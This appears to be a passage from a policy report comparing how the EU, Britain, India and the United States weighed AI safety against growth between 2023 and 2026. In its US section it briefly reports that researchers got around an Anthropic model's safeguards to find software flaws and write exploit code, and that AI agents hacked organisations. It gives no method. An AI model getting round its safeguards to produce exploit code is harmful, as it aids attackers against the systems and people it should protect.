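The five cases suggest that governments act on harms with visible victims whatever the summits discuss, while action on diffuse or future harms depends more on international forums. A harm should count as having a visible victim if a particular person or organisation can show that AI harmed them and take the matter to a regulator or a court. If "visible" just meant that the harm had attracted attention, the explanation would be circular.

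Some harms have identifiable victims, such as a woman whose photograph Grok altered or the family of a teenager who died after months of talking to a chatbot. Nobody can yet identify the people who would have filled jobs that were never advertised, or the possible victims of a future epidemic. If identifiable victims lead to action, sexual deepfakes and chatbots should have gained the most law and enforcement, and they did. Hacking is also good evidence, because official activity jumped once it had an identifiable victim, even though the Paris and Delhi declarations left it out and no summit in the series has met since July 2026.

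Banning nudification apps costs the AI industry very little, so a government that puts growth first loses almost nothing by doing it. That may help to explain the EU's ban, but low cost doesn't explain the action against OpenAI. The 42 states sent their subpoena about a week after the company had filed for a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $1 trillion, according to eWeek, and the October suits threaten its most popular product.

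Existing law is a stronger rival explanation. Prosecutors already had laws against child abuse imagery and deceptive marketing, but there was no ready-made law against a model that might help make a weapon. Five harms are too few to separate the effect of existing law from the effect of visible victims, who are often the reason those older laws exist.

The part of the explanation about forums has less evidence. The lapsed risk thresholds support it, and so do the observatories, which governments might not have planned without a summit to announce them at. But official testing for biological risks continued through two summits whose declarations omitted those risks.

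### Did talk of catastrophe neglect present harms?

Campaigners who objected to the Bletchley summit's focus on catastrophe listed specific present harms in an open letter to the British prime minister: management by algorithm, inaccurate profiling and biometric surveillance. Jeni Tennison, who runs the campaign group Connected by Data, recalls the letter in Deccan Herald.

The Bletchley declaration has only a general line about deceptive content, although sexual deepfakes were a serious problem by the time of the summit. One website alone hosted 43,000 deepfake videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues.

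They had a weaker case if they meant that attention to catastrophic risks was displacing government work on present harms. Britain's Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened. Parliament had worked on it for years, and the government finished it while preparing a meeting about extreme risks. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that attention to catastrophic risks doesn't displace public concern about present harms either.

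Talk of catastrophe declined at the later summits, which should have left more room for present harms. Jobs and energy did get more attention in Paris, but the harms in the campaigners' letter did not get more in Delhi. Many of those harms are already happening but are hard to see. For example, someone whom an algorithm wrongly rejects for a job may never find out. Attention seems to depend more on whether victims can tell they have been harmed than on whether the harm is present or future.

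Tennison thought Bletchley was exclusive and out of touch with public concerns, but now considers it the closest the series has come to concrete government commitments with real requirements for technology companies. Campaigners on present harms may have lost an ally when the people worried about catastrophe lost their place on the programme. In the October lawsuits over harm to children, the states also asked for a ban on OpenAI developing models that can improve themselves, unless it can show they are aligned with human values, according to The Free Press Journal. People worried about catastrophe have long wanted such a ban.

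## How the EU, the UK and India weighed safety against growth

Between 2024 and 2026, the EU, Britain and India all chose lighter or later AI rules and gave economic growth as a reason. All three were moving in that direction before the Paris summit opened. Contrary to what the summit texts might suggest, the EU postponed safeguards for job applicants and borrowers but kept to its timetable for rules on the most capable models.

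| | EU | UK | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | A more competitive economy with the same level of protection | Growth and better public services, with leadership in AI security | Development and wide access, with public trust |
| Main decisions | Withdraw a liability proposal, delay high-risk rules | Adopt a growth plan, postpone an AI bill | Issue voluntary guidelines, pass no AI law |
| Main reason given | No agreement on liability; late technical standards | Existing regulators and voluntary testing | Existing laws cover many of the risks |
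| Lost or delayed | Easier claims for victims; checks on hiring and credit systems | Binding duties for developers of the most powerful models | Nothing repealed, but no duty to test models |
| Kept | Duties for general-purpose models | Voluntary testing by the state | Binding rules on synthetic content |
| Who pressed for it | Mario Draghi, national leaders, large companies | Ministers and industry, perhaps also Washington | Start-ups and the IT ministry |

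### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, shaped the European debate with *The Future of European Competitiveness* in September 2024. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States mainly in technology, and that about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators made it hard for young companies to grow. EU leaders took up the report that October and called for a "simplification revolution" in Budapest on 8 November, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

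The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission had proposed in 2022, was the first AI measure to be dropped. A job applicant who suspects that an algorithm unfairly rejected them normally has to prove a fault inside a system that only the company can inspect. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault caused the harm.

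The Commission announced the withdrawal on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit, saying it foresaw no agreement on the text. Axel Voss, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the directive, objected that only big technology companies would benefit. Victims lost a right that had been proposed but never enacted. A revised EU law on defective products, which includes software, will apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data but not for discrimination, so it won't help the job applicant.

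The AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or works inside a medical device. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying these requirements. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, according to the transport partnership ERTICO. That was nine days before many of the requirements were due to start.

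| Requirement | Original date | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

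The original date for AI inside products comes from Agent Liability EU, a compliance website.

The EU's legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were running late, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected. The EU's standards bodies had missed an April 2025 deadline. The Commission had proposed starting the requirements earlier if the standards were ready, but Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates.

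The delay will have some lasting effects, because a high-risk system that is on the market before the new date is exempt until its developer significantly changes the design. The developer can keep selling new copies, so a company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could sell it for years without meeting the requirements. But software changes often, so many exemptions may be short. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

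Late standards explain only some of the changes to the AI Act. Companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it, but now they only have to support training for this. The legislators also took machinery out of the Act's direct scope. The Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028, so the protection of factory workers depends on how well it writes them.

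The rules closest to the concerns raised at Bletchley did not change. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, they must also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, less than six months after the Delhi summit, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers. The Omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The office will supervise most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and can inspect premises and impose fines.

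If the summits' neglect of catastrophic risk had influenced European law, these are the rules it would probably have weakened. They may have survived because they were already in force when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and governments tend to leave existing programmes alone. They also apply to few companies, most of them American, whereas the high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses.

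Businesses openly pushed for the delay. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesperson said there would be no pause. Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules that September, and the Commission proposed its delay two months later. This sequence is better evidence of business influence than most of the evidence about the summits, although the missing standards could have forced a delay without any lobbying. Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

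### Britain's missing AI bill

Britain preferred light rules well before the summits. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how Boris Johnson's government adopted a "pro-innovation" approach in 2021, partly to make use of Brexit, and left AI to existing regulators. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, the new Labour government promised stricter rules, with requirements for developers of the most powerful models.

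The AI Opportunities Action Plan followed in January 2025. It was written by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit. The government took up all 50 recommendations, aiming to "boost growth, raise living standards, transform public services" and create new companies. The plan also covered safety, recommending that the government keep supporting the AI Safety Institute. Davé (2026) pointed out in *AI Report Card Update!* that after a year the government had met 38 of the 50 commitments but only half of those on regulation.

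A draft of the promised AI bill was due by the end of 2024 and a consultation in autumn 2025, but neither had appeared by March 2026, according to *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that the King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill either. It did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies test products, including AI, in controlled real-world trials and give regulators a stronger duty to promote growth. The government argued that an inflexible regulatory system was "undermining the UK's competitive edge", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

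In that session ministers gave parliamentary time to a growth bill and none to an AI safety bill. There is no published evidence that the growth bill displaced the safety bill, though the result looks like crowding out. The draft safety bill was also already late before the Action Plan and the Paris summit. Davé suspected a "Washington effect", in which American caution about new laws made other governments less willing to intervene. That would help explain both the focus on growth and the delay to the safety bill.

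The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the delay in different ways. In August 2026, he said binding rules could follow if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, called that an overstatement. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without a licence, but no law forbids the training itself, and copyright law was not designed to test whether a model is dangerous.

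On 12 October, after AI agents had hacked several organisations, Narayan, the UK's AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that the announcement contained no timetable, obligations on developers or new regulatory powers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

The same speech revealed a drawback of relying on voluntary access. The AI Security Institute had just resumed testing American frontier models after the Trump administration blocked access for testers outside the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British law could have required a test before a company offered its model in Britain, but it could not have overruled Washington, so Britons might have had to wait for the model.

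By the end of November, safety was back at the top of the British government's agenda. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He also said that people at the leading AI companies had told him intervention was needed. He proposed four international guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and AI that serves the public good. He wants the G20 to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027.

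According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the latest Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services. A cybersecurity bill will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. But Burnham announced no bill to bind AI developers, more than two years after Labour promised one.

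### Why Britain did not sign in Paris

The British government said it refused to sign the Paris declaration because the text did too little, although the refusal can look like a retreat from safety. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Britain signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. Law Gazette concluded that Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration "apparently for contrary reasons".

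Few observers found the UK government's reasons for not signing the declaration fully convincing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was hard to identify what in the declaration the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied following Washington and said it had acted in the national interest.

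A year later Britain endorsed the Delhi text, which is even vaguer about governance and national security. Its stated objection to the Paris text therefore can't fully explain why it refused to sign that one, unless the government's standards had changed. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times. American influence could explain this, but two decisions are too few to establish it, and British ministers may have thought the Delhi text too weak to be worth refusing.

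### India keeps its rules light

India's preference for light rules also predates the summits. In April 2023, seven months before Bletchley, its IT ministry told Parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate AI. In March 2024 the ministry told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable or under-tested models. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later.

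Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit and called for shared standards that "address risks and build trust", according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025). The *India AI Governance Guidelines* followed that November. Balaraman Ravindran, who later led the Delhi summit's safety working group, chaired the committee that wrote them. The first of the seven principles is trust. Another is "innovation over restraint", which means that responsible innovation should come before caution if all else is equal.

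The committee recommended relying on existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights, and filling gaps as they appear. It also proposed a group to coordinate policy across ministries, a larger role for India's AI Safety Institute and a national database of AI incidents. The guidelines do not require companies to test models before release. The government did set binding rules where there were already visible victims, such as a three-hour deadline for removing unlawful synthetic content.

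India has a better case for this choice than Europe would. Most of the frontier models its people use come from abroad, so Indian rules can do more about how people use them than about how developers build them. A slow launch also hurts a farmer who can't get advice more than one who can already call an agronomist. But India's weaker control over foreign developers also gives it a reason to want outside tests of their models before people come to depend on them.

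Public spending shows the government's priorities more clearly than the guidelines do. The IndiaAI Mission, which pays for computing power, data and skills, has a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years. The safety institute's starting budget is up to 200 million rupees, about 0.2 percent of that. Some gap is expected because chips cost far more than researchers, but this one is very large. The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024, when safety was still the summits' main subject.

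### Do safety rules hold back growth?

Supporters of lighter rules argue mainly that compliance is expensive and that strict rules drive companies abroad. Opponents answer that people adopt technology they trust and that liability makes companies careful.

The high-risk requirements impose real costs, which weigh more heavily on small companies. In 2021 the Commission estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. But a company without a quality management system might pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A large company can spread that cost over 20 products, while for a start-up with a single product it could exceed the product's value. This is a stronger argument for simplifying procedures for small companies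 than for delaying the requirements for everyone.

Evidence from Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, also suggests that rules can be expensive. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer and colleagues compared European and American customers of a cloud-computing provider and estimated that the law raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20 percent on average. They did not set out to measure gains in privacy, so the result can't show whether the law was worth its cost.

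Easing such rules may not add much to growth either. The Commission expected its whole package of digital reforms, including the AI changes, to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, or about €11 per EU resident. Companies may gain more from launching products sooner, but the estimate does not include that.

Draghi reported that nearly 30 percent of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The AI Act can't have caused these moves because it became law in 2024. Draghi also blamed scarce venture capital and a fragmented market. A company that moves abroad must still comply with the Act if it sells in the EU.

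Rules that apply only where a model is trained are easier for developers to avoid. When the photo agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in Britain, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place there, Breese reports. Governments that fear developers will relocate therefore have a reason to regulate models where they are sold and used instead of where they are developed.

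Macron used the trust argument in Paris. The BBC reported that he wanted less red tape but told delegates, "We need these rules for AI to move forward". National adoption figures give this argument little support so far. Eurostat found that 42 percent of Danish companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with about 5 percent of Romanian ones, though both countries apply the AI Act. Skills, income and the mix of industries probably matter more than rules. Britain has no AI law, but adoption hasn't been rapid there either. The industry body techUK's *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) cites government research that found British uptake "cautious, uneven" and concentrated in narrow uses.

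A better test will be possible after December 2027, when the EU's high-risk rules will cover hiring software but not similar office software. Researchers will then be able to compare how quickly people adopt each kind.

Some evidence from other fields suggests that liability reduces harm. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) used data from American states from 1970 to 1998 and found that laws limiting drivers' liability for accidents led to more traffic deaths. An AI developer differs from a driver, but it may respond even more strongly to liability because it has lawyers to tell it what it could owe.

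Clear liability rules might also help growth. When the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, it argued that the law would increase AI adoption and cited a 2020 survey of European companies. Among those that planned to use AI but had not yet started, liability for damage was the most commonly named external obstacle, at 43 percent. The Commission later withdrew the proposal during a drive for competitiveness, without showing that its earlier argument was wrong.

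### Did the summits lead or follow?

| | Early step toward lighter rules | Time before the Paris summit | Later decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Draghi report, September 2024 | 5 months | High-risk delay, adopted July 2026 |
| UK | No draft AI bill by its target date, December 2024 | About 6 weeks | No AI bill in the King's Speech, May 2026 |
| India | No plans for an AI law, April 2023 | 22 months | Voluntary guidelines, November 2025 |

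The EU's worry about competitiveness goes back further than the table shows. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked Draghi to write his report in September 2023, about seven weeks before Bletchley. The worry was therefore already shaping EU policy when the summits began, and it later shaped the Paris agenda too. This common cause explains the EU's focus on growth better than the influence of the Paris summit does.

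Although early preparation doesn't rule out a smaller effect from the Paris summit, there was little sign of one in the following months. The summit could have made ministers more confident about decisions they were already considering, or given companies a good occasion to press them. But in July 2025, five months later, the Commission was still refusing to pause the AI Act, and Twycross wrote that the British government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation". Either government may have changed its mind by then without saying so publicly.

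Internal government papers could show an independent effect. Suppose British officials had a finished draft bill in January 2025, and minutes from March recorded that ministers shelved it because other governments had turned to growth at the Paris summit. That would be strong evidence, especially if the minutes did not mention American pressure or the dispute over copyright.

Without such papers, researchers could compare governments that faced equal American pressure and had similar economic worries but differed in their involvement in the summits. If the hosts and the governments that helped write the declarations loosened their rules more than the others, the summits probably had some effect. But few countries are suitable for this comparison, and hosts are unusual because they volunteer.

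Britain plans to put safety first at the G20 in 2027, which would test the effect of summit agendas in the other direction. A binding British law afterwards would not settle whether agendas matter, because the cyberattacks and warnings that moved safety up Burnham's agenda could also have led to the law. It would be more informative if G20 members that had no such attacks also tightened their rules.

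## United States policy before and after the growth-focused summits

American pressure may have affected other governments' AI policies, but the United States also changed its own policy twice in under two years. In January 2025, President Trump cancelled his predecessor's AI safety order. His administration later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which never mentions risk. By June 2026, the administration wanted early access to the most powerful models and had forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them. A change of president could explain the turn toward growth, but it cannot explain the partial turn back, which happened under the same president.

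| Date | Federal step | Reported prompt |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | End of Biden's AI order; new order to remove barriers to AI | Campaign promise |
| February 2025 | Vice President Vance's speech in Paris | The policy set in January |
| May 2025 | House vote for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, never enacted | Fear of losing a race with China |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | The January order |
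| 2 June 2026 | Order on voluntary early access to top models | Hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model |
| 12 June 2026 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | A report that researchers had got around one model's safeguards |
| 25 September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel with China | Talks agreed in May, then weeks of calls for stricter rules |

The growth measures came from an election and from rivalry with China. The safety measures mostly followed new capabilities or reports of danger, as the theory of policy windows would predict. Vance gave his speech at an AI summit, but the summit is not reported to have prompted any of the measures.

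### Removing barriers

Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. On 23 January he signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Revoking Biden's order may have removed less than Trump's campaign speeches suggested. The order had only two main kinds of rules for AI and cloud companies, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

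Vance spoke in Paris 19 days after the January order. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri, 2025). The summit therefore gave Vance an audience for a policy that already existed. If either influenced the other, Washington more likely influenced the summit.

Companies made the same case in March 2025, when the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. These submissions are good evidence that companies encouraged the administration, but they came two months after it had chosen its direction. The companies may have lobbied earlier in private.

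The Action Plan followed in July. *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II*, by the blogger treeofwoe (2026), describes it as 23 pages long and openly deregulatory. In March 2026, a month after the Delhi summit, the White House asked Congress to write the approach into law, since a later president could cancel an executive order.

Even that request opened with child protection. The White House wanted age checks, parental controls, and features to reduce sexual exploitation and self-harm, though it also warned Congress against "open-ended liability". This fits the pattern in other countries, where governments that put growth first still acted to protect visible victims.

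### The race argument

Supporters of these measures argue that the country with the best AI will be safer and richer, and that rules slow developers down. They conclude that the United States should have as few rules as possible until it has won. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters treat each month of extra speed as worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight.

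Abiri accepts security as the goal and argues that deregulation fails to deliver it. The race argument needs three assumptions:

- **A lead lasts.** Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too fast, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months.
- **Rules slow innovation a lot.** Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up investment by reducing uncertainty, and cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness.
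- **Speed without safeguards makes a country safer overall.** Abiri expects the reverse: more cyberattacks and disinformation soon, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually systems that nobody can control.

The first reply weakens the race argument most, but it is also a problem for supporters of regulation. If a Chinese developer can match a dangerous American model within months, an American test may only delay the danger. Rapid catch-up is therefore a reason to seek agreement with China and to adopt protections that work no matter who built the model, such as screening synthetic DNA orders, which Abiri mentions.

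A short lead could also matter more than Abiri allows. If an early advantage in hacking let one country disable another's defences, a lead of a few months might be enough. Nobody knows whether AI will offer such an advantage. The two-percent figure doesn't show whether it will, because it only compares the two countries' top models on a single leaderboard in early 2025.

Trump has claimed a much longer lead. In September 2026 he said it was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and gave it as a reason not to slow down. But a long lead leaves more time for caution. Delaying each release by 30 days for review would use up about 8 percent of a one-year lead, and a 90-day review about 25 percent. The loss would not grow with every model if developers kept working on the next one during the review. If the lead is only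 a few months, a 30-day review would use up a larger share of it, but a lead that short is also worth less.

### Blocking the states

With few federal rules left, the administration and its allies turned to limiting state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Abiri reports that supporters warned the United States would lose to China without it. The moratorium never became law.

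Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 calling for a single national policy on AI. Under that order, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In June 2026, members of both parties published a draft bill that would create federal rules and temporarily override some state rules.

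This threatens harm-prevention work more directly than anything in a summit declaration, because officials set out to remove existing protections and gave national competitiveness as the reason. The Colorado case concerns people treated unfairly by an algorithm, who were also among those who lost most from the EU's delay.

The states kept legislating all the same, and three of their laws cover the most capable models:

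- **California's SB 53** has applied since January 2026, the month before the Delhi summit. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.
- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
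- **Illinois's SB 315**, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

These laws are strong evidence that work to prevent harm has moved from the summits to state legislatures. At the Seoul summit, companies promised safety frameworks but faced no penalty for breaking the promise. After the Paris summit, three states made similar duties binding while the federal government was trying to stop them.

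The fines are small, though. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered by New York's law. Public embarrassment and the risk of lawsuits will probably do more to keep companies honest. The main duties in these laws also do not amount to government approval before a release, the approach the federal government turned to next.

### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected partners. The Center for American Progress traces the federal government's change of course to that announcement. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Technology companies and other parts of the White House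 objected.

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but called off the signing hours before the ceremony, reportedly after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that day that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Twelve days later he signed a lighter version in private. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the government's review window had shrunk from 90 days to 30.

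Those twelve days contain some of the best evidence that a concern for growth can weaken a safety measure. The text exists in two versions, and the later one, which followed a dated objection about competitiveness, has a shorter review. The evidence is incomplete, because the person who objected was a former official and the public record does not show who proposed 30 days. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, also calls the two versions nearly identical. The later version kept the review, which was voluntary in both.

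Under the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies first develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to "other trusted partners". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) counts the 30 days back from public release, but the order counts them back from the release to partners. Under the order's timing, a company that shares a model with partners months before the public would also have to offer it to the government months earlier than JURIST's account implies.

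Trump also ordered a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse could prevent harm even if no developer submitted a model for review.

The order rules out mandatory licensing. The administration gave up little by doing so because, as Just Security points out, it could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress. Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, thought the order was too weak.

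CAISI, the renamed American safety institute, was already signing testing agreements with developers before President Trump's AI cybersecurity order. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) therefore overstates the change when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. The order did add a risk threshold, which covers only hacking and which US intelligence agencies were told to set in secret. Work on the common risk thresholds planned in Seoul had lapsed, and other countries can't use the American threshold because they aren't allowed to see it.

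### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either, including Anthropic's own employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

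The trigger was a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work and reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, said such information helped defenders far more than attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*.

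A White House official gave Politico a different account, calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The two accounts could both be true, since even a minor flaw may have alarmed officials who had no agreed way to judge its severity.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, share information about misuse, and supply staff and computing power for tests. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed Anthropic's duty to work with the government on "protocols and standards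 and releases".

It is hard to say whether the shutdown made anyone safer. The promises of access could be valuable for years. But if weaker models could do the same thing, attackers lost little in those 19 days, while defenders lost Mythos 5, their most capable tool. Some defenders regained access only after the government approved a set of American organisations on 26 June.

That same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a wide release twelve days later. Both the Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and Adam Conner at the Center for American Progress responded to the two cases by calling the system involuntary licensing in practice, though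 their politics are quite different.

Politics may partly explain the administration's treatment of Anthropic. The Pentagon had been in a dispute with the company since February and labelled it a supply-chain risk in March. Adam Thierer, of the libertarian R Street Institute, said in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* that the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". If that was the main motive, the export controls should not count as safety work. The request to OpenAI, which had no such dispute, suggests that security concerns were real too, although the administration negotiated with OpenAI and issued an order to Anthropic.

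The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and refused to publish it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review such models, but objects that this review had no published criteria, timelines or legal basis. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026, Lawfare). That uncertainty matters outside the United States because Britain's AI Security Institute had only just regained access to American models after Washington blocked foreign testers. The block was meant to protect Americans, but it had interrupted safety work elsewhere.

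### Trump, Xi and the November statements

In September, after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slower pace, Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel to warn each other about incidents. Their announcements, as given in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and the Chinese government used "AI".

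Trump and Xi had already agreed on AI talks in Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), so the companies' appeals did not start the dialogue. The appeals may have helped produce the incident channel, or at least made it more attractive to announce.

Trump did not offer to restrain AI. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the meeting he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and afterwards he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes it very difficult for them to take strong action together.

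Trump's statements varied through the autumn. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a task force under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

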